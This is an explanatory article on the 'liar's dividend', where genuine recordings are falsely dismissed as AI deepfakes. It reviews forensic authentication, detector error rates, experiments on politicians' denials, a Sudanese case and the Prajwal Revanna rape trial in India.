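# Who gains and who loses when AI makes recorded evidence deniable

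## What it takes to prove a recording, and to deny one

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The term originated in pornography in the late 2010s, when a Reddit user posted a tool that put celebrities' faces into sex videos. Others soon used the technique for politics, fraud and harassment. Cloning a voice now takes a few minutes of sample speech and an account with a commercial service.

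Most worry about deepfakes concerns people who believe a fake, but someone caught on a genuine recording can also claim that software made it. Listeners who know what software can do may accept the excuse. These disputes raise three separate questions: whether the recording is genuine, whether people believed the denial, and who bore the burden of the dispute. Even if the recording is genuine and the denial fails, the person who made the recording may have spent a year and their savings on the dispute.

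### The chain behind a recording

Suppose a warehouse worker uses her phone to record a manager threatening to dismiss anyone who reports an accident. She sends a copy through a messaging app to a colleague, who passes it to a labour inspector. If the inspector believes the recording, it is because the phone picked up the sound and stored it in a file, the copies match that file, and the worker can say where she stood and whose voice it is. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026), a legal study of evidence before the International Criminal Court, uses the word "provenance" for this documented history of how an item travelled "from event to courtroom".

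The manager can attack any link by claiming that somebody planted the file on the phone, that software generated the voice, that the colleague cut out the sentence that showed the remark was a joke, or that the worker has a grudge. Only the claim about software is new, but it makes the older objections easier to believe. Messaging apps often strip out metadata (the time, place and device details that a phone writes into a file), and people often lose the originals. Dashti points out that such gaps may be innocent and still be used to allege manipulation.

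In court, the side that offers a recording must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. The judge or jury may still give an authenticated recording little weight in their decision. A party that responds by saying the other side's recording may be AI-generated is using what lawyers call a deepfake defence. Legal systems differ on who then has to prove what. Outside court there is no such procedure, and employers, newspapers and families decide based on whatever they have heard so far.

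### The liar's dividend

Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can escape responsibility for real words and actions by calling a genuine recording fake. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) named this benefit the liar's dividend. They wrote that it "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because warnings about fakes also make a liar's denial more believable. They also foresaw a riskier tactic, in which the accused person releases a doctored recording that contradicts the accusation.

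This was a prediction in 2019, but there is now some evidence about the public's side of it. In Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they listened to clips and called each one real or fake. They identified 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. Their accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, meaning they more often mistook real speech for fake. The players were volunteers, and the two games used different clips, which may explain part of the fall. The game also measured suspicion of anonymous voices, not whether a known politician's denial changes opinion.

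A claim that a recording is fake is a false denial if the recording is genuine and a true denial if it is fabricated. Because the two sound exactly alike, nobody can simply ignore denials. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, Democrats in the state received automated phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Anyone who called that recording fake was right, and the US telecommunications regulator later fined the consultant behind it $6 million. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, discuss this alongside a clip from India's 2024 election campaign that fits neither category well. Somebody cut a genuine recording of a senior minister's speech so that its meaning reversed. The clip is misleading, but AI did not make it. Much of what people call a deepfake is ordinary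 editing, which a test for AI will not find.

### Three tests older than AI detectors

The oldest test is to ask somebody who was there. The worker can say that she made the recording, that the voice is the manager's and that nothing is missing. No analysis of a file can tie sound to an event so directly. But her evidence depends on her memory and honesty, and the manager's lawyer will challenge both. Often no witness is available. In war crimes cases, investigators value phone videos partly because they survive when witnesses have died, fled or become too frightened to speak. Other records of the same event can still support a recording that has no witness. Dashti's list of supporting evidence includes satellite images, weather data and matches to a known place or time of day.

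Provenance is the second test. An investigator asks for the original file and the phone, checks the metadata, and computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes. If the investigator computes the hash on the day the file arrives, anyone can later confirm that the file has not changed since. But the hash cannot show that the file was authentic on that day, and even a wholly synthetic file can have an orderly record of uploads and storage from the moment it was created.

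Signing a recording at the moment of capture is meant to close that gap. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. A camera or app that follows it attaches a manifest, a record of the file's origin and later edits, and seals it with a cryptographic signature. Dashti recommends checking a manifest in stages: whether it is valid, whether the signer is trustworthy, what it asserts, and whether that assertion matters to the dispute. A valid manifest shows that nobody has altered its assertions since signing, but not that the signer is honest or that the scene in front of the lens was what it appeared to be. Anybody can also remove the manifest, which leaves an ordinary unsigned file.

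The third test is forensic analysis of the signal. An examiner looks for breaks in the background noise, traces of repeated compression, and words whose acoustics do not fit the room. Mains hum can help date a recording. Equipment on mains power hums at the frequency of the electricity grid, nominally 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. That frequency drifts slightly from moment to moment, in the same way across the whole grid. If somebody has kept a log of the drift, an examiner can match the hum in a recording to a date and time. A sudden jump in the hum may mark a cut. A phone outdoors may pick up no hum, and compression can remove it. A match shows only when the recording was made, since a person who plays a fake through a loudspeaker and records it in an ordinary room also captures genuine hum.

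Voice comparison is the forensic test that matters most for the manager. The examiner compares the disputed voice with a known sample and reports a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed similarities are if both recordings are of the same person than if they are of different people. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the speaker is the same. But a good clone is built to sound like the same speaker. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, gave a practising Czech examiner 20 recordings, some genuine and some partly or wholly synthetic, and told the examiner to consider whether they were synthetic. The four genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. Four clones from an older open-source system all scored below 1, and the examiner suspected every one. Of four clones from a commercial service, ElevenLabs, two scored 32.7 and 14.9, well within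 the genuine range, and the examiner flagged neither. When the researchers replaced one sentence of a genuine recording with an ElevenLabs clone, the examiner missed it in three of four cases.

A test with one examiner and 20 recordings shows that this failure can happen, but gives little indication of how often. The clones were also made in 2024, and current ones would probably do even better. In disputes over genuine recordings, a voice match can rebut a manager who says "that is not my voice", but not one who says a machine imitated it.

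### What AI detectors get wrong

A detector is software that estimates whether a file is AI-generated. Its two kinds of error help different people. Missing a fake hurts someone who truthfully denies the recording. If the detector flags a genuine recording, a person who falsely denies it gains what looks like a laboratory finding. Users can make one error rarer by moving the threshold at which the software flags a file, but the other then becomes more common.

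Detectors do best on audio, and the best published figures are very good. The developer Neural Defend reported in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) that its audio detector made three errors on 4,524 files in an October 2026 comparison of commercial services. But the worker's recording is not a benchmark file, and it went through a messaging app. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), heavy compression raised one audio detector's error score from about 8 to about 25. Kim, Park and colleagues found in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) that some low-quality compression formats cause errors mainly on genuine speech, which the detector stops recognising as real. This matters because victims and witnesses tend to have poor copies of authentic recordings.

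Video is harder. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested their own company's detector on 814 clips that had circulated in 2024. At its standard setting, it caught 58% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine clips. When they tightened the setting so that it flagged only 1% of genuine clips, it caught 24% of the fakes. It caught 80% of 17,039 newly generated videos from the summer of 2026, but that collection held no genuine clips, so it gives no false-alarm rate. An independent comparison, *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), ran three commercial video tools on political clips from social media. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 77%, and all three would have scored higher by calling every clip fake.

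That last result reflects the limits of accuracy as a measure as much as the quality of the tools. If most of the test clips are fake, a program that always answers "fake" scores well. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a set of 79 fake and 21 genuine images. Such a program would be 79% accurate on that set despite having no skill, and it would label every genuine image a forgery. A single accuracy figure is therefore close to worthless in a dispute. Anyone weighing a detector's result needs to know how often it calls genuine files fake and how often it misses fakes, on material like the file in question.

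Detectors can wrongly flag many genuine photographs as AI-generated. Modern phones use neural networks to sharpen pictures and merge several exposures, which leaves traces somewhat like those of an AI image generator. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve research detectors on 9,115 genuine smartphone photos. With alarm thresholds set on recent AI images, the detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the real photos. The one detector that flagged fewer than 20% was worse than chance at spotting recent fakes. The detectors were free research models rather than commercial products, and most of the photos came from older phones with little of the new processing, so the false alarm rate for photos from the newest phones is still unknown.

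### Who pays for the answer

It is easy to say that a recording could be AI, but answering that claim may take the original file, the phone, the platform's records, a laboratory and an expert willing to testify. Dashti calls this an asymmetric cost structure and adds that a denial can be useful even if it convinces nobody. It may delay a case, force the other side to hire experts, or give a government a phrase to repeat in public.

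Experts are scarce, and their work is slow. Malinka and colleagues counted three people in the Czech Republic who routinely did forensic voice comparison for criminal cases. Two of them took part in the study, and each spent two to three hours judging 65 short recordings by ear, before any laboratory work. A case with one disputed call can wait for one of these experts, but a worker with a wage claim probably can't.

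In 2018 a doctored image showed Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting in Florida, tearing up the US Constitution, when she had actually torn up a shooting target. Chesney and Citron explain that the fake did limited damage because the genuine picture was already in wide circulation, journalists were paying close attention, and the forgery was poor. Even so, many people believed it. A person with a private recording usually has neither a published original to point to nor close attention from the press.

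The imbalance can also hurt the accused. A defendant facing a fabricated recording may have no access to the original file or to an expert, while the prosecution has both. That defendant would lose if courts dismissed every denial until someone proved the recording was fake. But if every denial triggered a full laboratory examination, anyone who wanted to delay a case could do so by denying a recording.

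### What signing does to unsigned recordings

Darapaneni and colleagues turn the liar's dividend into arithmetic. They ask how likely an unsigned recording is to be genuine once it has passed a detector. Let π be the share of circulating recordings that are synthetic, s the share of fakes that the detector catches, f the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags, and c the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature. Then:

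P(genuine) = (1−π)(1−c)(1−f) / [(1−π)(1−c)(1−f) + π(1−s)]

The liar's dividend is whatever remains: one minus this probability.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 recordings are synthetic, that nobody signs any of them, and that a detector catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine recordings. The detector passes 760 of the 800 genuine recordings and 40 of the 200 fakes. Of the 800 that pass, 95% are genuine, so the dividend is 5%.

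If 90% of genuine recordings carry a signature, only 80 genuine ones remain unsigned, and 76 of those pass. The same 40 fakes also pass. An unsigned recording that passes is now genuine in 76 cases out of 116, about 66%, and the dividend on it is 34%. The recording and the detector are the same as before, and the figures have changed only because other people have started signing their recordings.

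Assuming an 80% detector is optimistic for video. The same formula gives lower figures with the error rates that Miyachi and Uys measured on real clips. In each row, 20% of all recordings are synthetic.

| Detector | Genuine, if nobody signs | Genuine, if 90% of real recordings carry a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of fakes, 5% false alarms | 95% | 66% |
| Catches 58%, 14% false alarms | 89% | 45% |
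| Catches 24%, 1% false alarms | 84% | 34% |
| No detector | 80% | 29% |

The formula covers recordings that pass the detector. If the detector flags 58% of fakes and 14% of genuine recordings, it would flag about 116 fakes and 110 genuine recordings out of every 1,000, so a flagged recording would be only slightly more likely to be fake than genuine.

These are illustrations, and the 20% is an assumption. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their model, which assumes that people revise their beliefs in proportion to the evidence, although research on fake news suggests that most do not. They also assume that nobody can forge a signature. Coverage is low today, so the right-hand column describes a possible future. They welcome that future because the audience could then learn something from a missing signature, and the dividend on signed recordings would fall to zero.

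Relying on signatures to prove recordings would benefit organisations that choose their own cameras, such as broadcasters and police forces, but it would exclude many other people. Some own old phones that can't sign recordings, and some hold a copy that lost its manifest when a friend forwarded it. A signature that records the device and the time of capture may identify a whistleblower. A victim of abuse may hold a video that the abuser made, in which case only the abuser, who now wants to deny it, could have signed it.

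The formula is unfair to all these people because its value for c is an average over everybody's recordings. Among people who have no means of signing, c is zero, and if fakes are no more common among them, an unsigned recording that passes the first detector is still genuine 95% of the time. The drop to 66% comes entirely from not knowing, or not asking, where the recording came from. Dashti reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds, arguing that a missing credential is ordinarily neutral and counts against a recording only if one should reasonably have existed or if somebody removed it. A judge can apply that rule, given time and some evidence about the phone. An employer or an online crowd is more likely to ask why the recording isn't signed, and the person who denies it will be the first to raise the question.

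## Experiments on politicians who call a real scandal fake

A politician who calls a recording fake has an easier task than a manager who does so before a labour inspector, because voters never have to rule on whether the recording is genuine. The denial works if enough of them keep supporting the politician, whatever they think of the tape. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, faced leaked audio in which he disparaged women and Black people. He called the tapes phony and accused his opponents of releasing them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Experts confirmed that the recordings were genuine, but it is unclear whether the denial helped him, because nobody knows how he would have fared if he had kept quiet. Experiments can measure the effect of a denial by comparing it with silence.

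### Five experiments with American adults

For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had made an offensive remark, mostly about race, gender or identity. The *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* names the politicians as Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. None of them was in office or running for it during the experiments. In two experiments, some people watched the original clip, about ten seconds long, while others read a transcript. The other three used only text.

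After the scandal, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others read a statement that the researchers had written in his name. One version cast doubt on information in general, saying in effect that nobody can know what is true. The researchers modelled it on remarks like those of Spain's foreign minister, who in 2017 responded to photographs of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake ones. The other version blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally, much as Fouts did. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

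The table shows the change in support compared with silence in the two experiments that used video. Changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Schiff and colleagues call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized, as some political psychologists do, but by the more common convention in psychology it is small.

| Experiment | Text, casting doubt | Text, blaming opponents | Video, casting doubt | Video, blaming opponents |
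|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 | no clear effect | 0.14 |

Among people who read about the scandal in 2021, 44% opposed the politician if he stayed silent, and 32% to 34% opposed him if he called the story misinformation. People usually quote this drop of 10 to 12 percentage points as proof of the liar's dividend. In 2022, the denials lowered opposition by about 9 points, from 58%. They also worked on people from the other party, but mostly moved them from strong to milder opposition, which may not change their votes. Members of the politician's own party moved from neutral to supportive.

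But the readers had no recording in front of them, so the politician did not have to explain away his own face and voice. Only the video groups tested whether a politician gains by calling a genuine recording fake, and three of those four comparisons showed no clear gain. A small gain is still possible. When the researchers dropped the question about donating, which few people agree to do for anybody, their 2022 estimate for casting doubt on a video was 0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. The two denials also differed in what people had to accept, since the reply to the text was that the story was false and the reply to the video was that somebody had made a deepfake.

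Politicians clearly gained against video evidence in only one case, when they blamed opponents in the November 2022 experiment. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021. The researchers, writing for Brookings, suggested that false claims of deepfakes may work better as awareness grows. In their paper, they add that the later experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited people through a different survey company, which could also explain the result.

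### Apologies, plain denials and fact-checks

Politicians can also apologize instead of lying. In October 2021 Schiff and colleagues gave 2,996 people a written account of a scandal, followed by an apology, a flat denial or a claim that the story was misinformation. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim of misinformation than after the apology, and 0.05 higher after the flat denial. The 0.05 difference could be chance, as could the difference between the two kinds of denial.

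Politicians have always been able to say "I never said that". If that denial works about as well as a claim of misinformation, much of what politicians gain from the claim would have existed without fakes. Schiff and colleagues concede this, but add that fakes may have made plain denials more believable too. Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and they compared the two kinds of denial only with text.

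The second experiment also tested a remedy. Some participants who had read the politician's claim of misinformation then read a statement, presented as coming from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, confirming that he had made the remarks. The claim had raised support by 0.08, and the fact-check brought support back to the level it would have had if he had said nothing. That is encouraging, but the gain was small to begin with, and the stakes were low because the scandals were old. The politician also didn't respond to the fact-check, as a real politician usually would. At the end, fewer than 2% of participants clicked on the links they were offered about how to spot false stories.

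### Support without belief

The evidence is mixed on whether a denial works by making people doubt the scandal. In three of the experiments, claims of misinformation raised support for the politician without clearly reducing belief in the scandal. In the last one, researchers asked more directly whether the politician really said the words. Only 44% of people who read the story with no response from the politician thought so, compared with 36% of those who also saw the statement casting doubt and 35% of those who saw the one blaming opponents.

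Strangely, people in the second experiment who believed the politician's denial were no less likely than others to believe the scandal. Schiff and colleagues suspect that some participants answered loosely or were expressing loyalty. They also suggest that a denial may win support by showing that the politician is willing to fight the press. Either way, a denial can help a politician even if it doesn't change whether people believe the scandal.

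Trust in the media was no lower after a denial than after silence. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a denial than after an apology, perhaps because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporters were right.

### A much larger effect in Germany

Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought Schiff and colleagues had dismissed video too soon. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* reports their online experiment, run in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of an American politician slurring words during a speech, either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either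 an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake.

Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7, then rated the clip from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided.

| Average rating | After deepfake claim | After apology |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan, leadership | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Comey, leadership | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Phelan, clip manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 |
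| Comey, clip manipulated | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The leadership gain was large, close to one standard deviation. Trust in the media did not differ between the groups. The claim also made people more inclined to judge a genuine clip manipulated, although in Comey's case it only moved them to undecided. People who watched the Phelan clip were undecided even after reading an apology in his name.

Grohmann and colleagues argue that this misjudgement explains the gain in leadership ratings, but by their own figures it accounts for only about a sixth of the gain. The deepfake claim raised the manipulation rating by 0.94 points, and each extra point on that scale went with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives about 0.20 points of the total 1.22-point difference, and the rest comes from something else.

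Even the sixth is uncertain, because the researchers randomly chose which statement people read but could not assign their judgement of the clip. People who already liked the politician may have been readier to call the video fake, which would inflate the link. However, measuring that judgement with a single question tends to hide part of a real link. The most obvious explanation for the other five-sixths is the apology, which admitted to being drunk at work. The scores fit that reading, since politicians who denied the video scored near the middle of the scale, about where a viewer might place a stranger, while those who apologised scored a full point below it. But without a group that saw no response, nobody can tell how much the lie helped and how much the apology hurt.

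### Why the two sets of results differ

The choice of comparison explains some of the disagreement but probably not all of it. Schiff and colleagues compared their video denials with silence, which leaves viewers unsure whether the scandal is real, whereas an apology confirms it. But when they compared a denial with an apology, using text, the advantage was only about a tenth of the German one. The kind of scandal may account for much of the difference. The German participants were rating competence, and a politician who admits to being drunk in the legislature damages that reputation more than one who apologises for an offensive remark.

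Grohmann and colleagues put more weight on familiarity. Participants found half of the American clips at least somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have encountered before. A denial is therefore unlikely to work against a clip that was on the evening news years ago. This seems plausible, and if true, it is bad for people outside politics, because almost nobody has seen a private person's recording before the dispute begins.

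The participants also differed. The Germans could not vote for either politician and had no party loyalty at stake. They were also judging slurred speech in a foreign language, which must have made it harder to be sure what they had heard. Schiff and colleagues matched their samples to the US adult population on age, gender and race, and had many more people in each group.

The timing of the experiments may also matter. Image, voice and video generators became widely available between late 2022 and early 2024, and viewers may have learned to take a deepfake claim more seriously. The German experiment cannot show whether they did, because it also differed in many other ways. A single experiment would settle most of the argument if it used unfamiliar clips and compared politicians' silence, apologies, flat denials and deepfake claims.

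### Warnings about genuine videos

Studies of warning labels give some evidence of how far doubt can weaken a video. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) filmed an actor playing a local official who admits to taking a bribe. In April 2023 they showed the film to American participants and asked whether the official was guilty, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). People who saw the genuine film with no warning gave an average rating of 2.18. The average was 1.49 among those who got a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and 1.29 among those falsely told that this film was a deepfake, which was not clearly lower than with the general reminder.

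The general reminder did not make people more likely to say that the film was fake, but it did lower their confidence in the man's guilt. This result resembles the American finding that support can rise while belief in the scandal does not change. It also bears out Chesney and Citron's worry that educating the public about fakes helps liars.

After the false notice, 66% of viewers still judged the official guilty based on the film, compared with 90% of those who had no warning. Each group had only about 40 people. In a later experiment with British participants, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, a false notice lowered the rating from 2.00 to 1.56, a drop that could be due to chance. The September 2024 experiment did not show a larger effect than the 2023 one, as it should have if doubts about video had simply grown with time, but the two used different stories and audiences.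 A warning that seems to come from a platform is also probably more persuasive than a denial from the person accused.

The same research is discouraging for anyone making a true denial. Clark and Lewandowsky also showed people a fabricated confession after telling them it was fake. Just over half still judged the man guilty because of what he said in it. The researchers caution that participants may have treated the video as part of a fictional story rather than as evidence. But *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which fabricated clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the harm. A fact-check may therefore remove a liar's gain more completely than it restores an honest person's reputation.

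### What mock jurors worried about

Unlike voters, jurors must listen to the evidence and reach a verdict. The TRUE project at Swansea University, which studies trust in footage recorded by ordinary people, staged a mock trial in September 2023 around a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. According to Swansea University, Bellingcat's investigators had verified the video, and the defence questioned how far a jury could rely on a post whose unknown maker could not testify.

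Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, report that the jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert. They argued more about whether the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt than about deepfakes, and they were uneasy that the person who filmed the video was not there to answer questions. A Swansea chapter, *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence*, likewise finds that people who decide cases want a known source, corroboration and an expert.

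This is in some tension with a warning from the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), where a researcher predicted that if lawyers keep calling real footage fake, jurors will give video "little or no weight". One mock trial cannot rule that out, especially as its jurors had help from an expert, which many parties cannot afford, and met before convincing AI video was easy to make. *Blockchain on Trial*, a Princeton thesis that also used a mock jury, argues that a secure digital record of a file's history cannot by itself settle a deepfake defence, because so much depends on the psychology of jurors.

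### Who has not been in the experiments

All four politicians in the American experiments were men. The German experiment used one man and one woman, and the deepfake claim helped him by 1.42 points and her by 1.06. That gap could easily be chance, and the two also differed in party and state and appeared in different clips. With 182 participants, the experiment could only have detected a very large difference between them. Party has been tested better, and Schiff and colleagues found similar gains among Republican and Democratic participants.

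Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, varied a speaker's accent, but the speaker was an accuser in a fabricated video. They gave the same AI-generated woman either a British or an Indian accent and asked 1,250 British participants about the politician she accused. They expected prejudice to make the Indian-accented witness less believable, but participants found her slightly more believable, possibly because the synthetic British accent sounded more artificial to them. The result is weak evidence about whose denials people accept, and it suggests that an oddity in the recording can easily outweigh the social difference researchers want to measure.

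None of these teams tested a denial by a teacher, a police officer, a company director or a violent partner, or a denial made to an employer, a family or an online crowd that knows both sides. Schiff and colleagues list audio-only recordings as an open question, although many real disputes involve leaked calls and secret audio. Their scandals concerned offensive words, and the German one concerned drinking, so the experiments did not test denials of violence or abuse. They also included no victim who had to prove that a recording was real and could lose a livelihood, and participants lost nothing by believing the politician.

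### A denial that failed in Sudan

In July 2023, three months into Sudan's civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol responded to a leaked recording in which he and two other men discussed the 2018 revolution and its leaders in terms that angered many Sudanese. He posted a joint statement on Twitter saying that AI had made the recording. He pointed out that samples of their voices were publicly available and blamed political opponents, using both strategies that Schiff and colleagues had tested. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) reports that investigations found the recording authentic.

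Mohamed then sorted 105 of the most-liked replies to the statement. In 91.4% of them the writer distrusted Ardol's account, and in 1.9% the writer believed it. Many gave technical reasons, saying that AI could not have produced the recording's overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. That was a good argument in 2023, but it weakens as the software improves. Others said they had known Ardol's character for years and did not need the recording. The most-liked replies to a politician in trouble probably overstate how many people disbelieved him, and they are weak evidence of whether his own supporters believed the excuse.

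Eight months later an Israeli news presenter posted a recording in which the head of Sudan's army seemed to plan attacks on civilians. The recording was an AI fake, and 82.1% of the top replies expressed distrust of the post. Only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed counted concerned AI. Far more replies attacked the presenter's motives, and some accepted the recording as real but defended what the general appeared to say. In both cases most people who replied reached the right verdict, often because they distrusted the person posting. Judging a recording by whom they trust could have misled them if a politician they trusted had denied a genuine one.

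## The Prajwal Revanna trial: proving an abuser's own videos

Some people who replied to Ardol judged the recording by what they already thought of him. A criminal court needs better evidence, and the trial of Prajwal Revanna, a former Indian member of parliament, shows how much it can take to prove a recording even when the accused made it himself. In August 2025 a court in Bengaluru found that Revanna had repeatedly raped a woman who worked for his family and had filmed it on his phone. The video showed her clearly but did not show his face.

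### The leak and the denial

Revanna is a grandson of the former prime minister H. D. Deve Gowda. He had represented the district of Hassan, in the southern state of Karnataka, since 2019 and was standing again in April 2024. Just before the vote, people began finding USB drives in parks, stadiums and bus stops. The drives held sexually explicit clips of many women, and the clips soon spread online. South First's *Prajwal Revanna case* (2026) describes a police charge sheet that traces them to Revanna's former driver. The driver allegedly got the passwords to Revanna's phone, copied more than 2,000 photos and videos, fell out with the family over his job and some land, and then joined forces with one of Revanna's political rivals.

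On 23 April, three days before Hassan voted, Revanna's polling agent complained to the cybercrime police that people were going door to door with "morphed" photos and videos, according to South First's *‘Morphed videos, photos of JD(S) MP Prajwal Revanna being circulated’* (2024). NDTV attributed a similar complaint to Revanna, who said the videos were meant to "poison the minds of voters". In India "morphed" is a common word for any doctored picture, and neither complaint, as reported, blamed AI. The claim still relied on the liar's dividend, since it could persuade only people who knew such videos can be faked.

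The family gave inconsistent accounts of the videos. NDTV's *Sex Scandal Hits Karnataka Poll Season* reports that Revanna's father, a state legislator, complained that rivals were making a conspiracy out of "old videos", a description that comes close to admitting they were real. In June 2023 Revanna had obtained a court order against 86 media organisations because he expected a leak of explicit material. Someone expecting fakes might seek the same order, so it doesn't prove he knew the clips were genuine, but it makes his later surprise harder to believe.

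Prajwal Revanna flew to Germany the morning after the vote. The state government, which a rival party controlled, set up a special investigation team, and police arrested him when he came back on 31 May.

### Identifying a man without a face

The team had to prove that the video showed a real event and that Revanna was the man in it. The usual tests for editing could not identify the man. According to The News Minute's *How did the SIT prove Prajwal Revanna’s guilt?*, only his hands and genitals were visible.

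Investigators found two studies, one from Turkey and one from Japan, in which examiners had identified a suspect by comparing his body with pictures. Police forces abroad use the method mainly in child abuse cases, where the abuser also tends to stay out of the frame. Revanna agreed to a general medical examination but refused to let anyone photograph his body, and the doctors hesitated too. The team went to a judge, who approved the photographs under Section 53A of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which covers medical examinations of people accused of rape. According to The Week (2025), specialists in dermatology, urology and orthopaedics then helped the forensic team compare pigmentation, moles, scars and vein patterns. They found about ten matching marks.

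One of the prosecutors, Ashok Nayak, said in ThePrint's *How videos recorded by Prajwal Revanna himself sealed his fate* that the method was "like fingerprint analysis". That is generous, because ten matches mean little unless we know how many marks the examiners compared and how often other men have the same ones. But few men could have used that phone in those rooms, so even a fairly crude comparison could rule out most of the others.

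The voice in the video also matched a sample of Revanna's. A good clone might have matched too, but the dates make one less likely. The charge sheet on the leak alleges that in 2021 the driver falsely reported his own phones lost to avoid suspicion. If he already had the copies by then, they existed before anyone could easily generate convincing video.

Police also compared the video with Revanna's rooms at the family's farmhouse and its house in Bengaluru. The floor tiles, curtains and wall decorations matched. This tied the video to places he controlled, although a forger who started from genuine footage of those rooms would have reproduced the same tiles.

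The DNA evidence was stronger because it did not depend on the video. Investigators found a petticoat belonging to the survivor at the farmhouse. An officer told Deccan Herald that it carried semen matching Revanna's and traces of her DNA, and that the stains were intact after three years. ThePrint reports that the same petticoat was visible in one of the videos. The defence would have had to argue that somebody planted or mishandled the evidence, because claiming that the video was morphed would not have explained the DNA.

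### The phone and the test for editing

Accounts of the phone are harder to reconcile. The News Minute reports that police showed Revanna had the phone when he shot the video and later passed it to his driver. *When power turns predator*, the same outlet's account of the 480-page judgment, describes evidence from Apple that an iPhone linked to Revanna had recorded and stored the videos. Revanna denied owning an iPhone. The court concluded that he had destroyed the phone and also convicted him of destroying evidence. There may have been two phones, but that is a guess.

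On appeal, his lawyer, Sidharth Luthra, challenged this part of the case, saying that police had never formally demanded the iPhone and asking why they had not sought information from its manufacturer, according to Bar and Bench's *Prajwal Revanna tells Karnataka High Court*. This is hard to reconcile with the reported evidence from Apple.

It is also unclear which videos a laboratory tested for editing. In September 2024 a prosecutor told the Karnataka High Court that the state forensic laboratory had found one video genuine, continuous and unedited. But The News Minute's *Forensic report confirms Prajwal Revanna’s voice sample matches rape video* describes the woman in it as in her 60s. The survivor in the trial was 47, so the video may have been evidence in a different case.

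A week earlier, at another bail hearing, Revanna's lawyer had cited a laboratory report that supposedly said a video could not be construed as genuine. If the report did say that, it did not necessarily mean the video was fake, because an examiner with a poor copy may be unable to confirm that a file is genuine and still find no sign of editing. Bar and Bench's *Video's authenticity, delay in FIR and consent* reports that the same lawyer also argued that the acts, if they happened, were consensual. Defence lawyers often argue in the alternative like this, but the two arguments are hard to reconcile, since a fabricated encounter cannot have been consensual. In the case of the older woman, the prosecutor said the soundtrack disproved consent because it recorded her protests and cries.

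### The witness and the verdict

By the time of the trial the defence was relying mainly on other arguments. It said that the case was political, that there was no record of the survivor's employment, and that she could not prove she had been at the farmhouse. Judge Santhosh Gajanan Bhat rejected these arguments and convicted Revanna on 1 August 2025. The next day he sentenced him to prison for the rest of his natural life and ordered that the survivor receive ₹1,125,000 in compensation.

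Investigators and prosecutors said the victim's testimony was crucial, even with the laboratory work. She broke down several times in court, including when she saw the video, but a prosecutor said she "did not hesitate" under cross-examination. The Tribune reported that the state argued on appeal that a victim's testimony is legally enough to uphold a conviction. Other courts have convicted with no laboratory proof. In Revanna's case, the forensic evidence meant the judge did not have to choose between the word of a farm labourer and that of a member of parliament.

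### The price of one conviction

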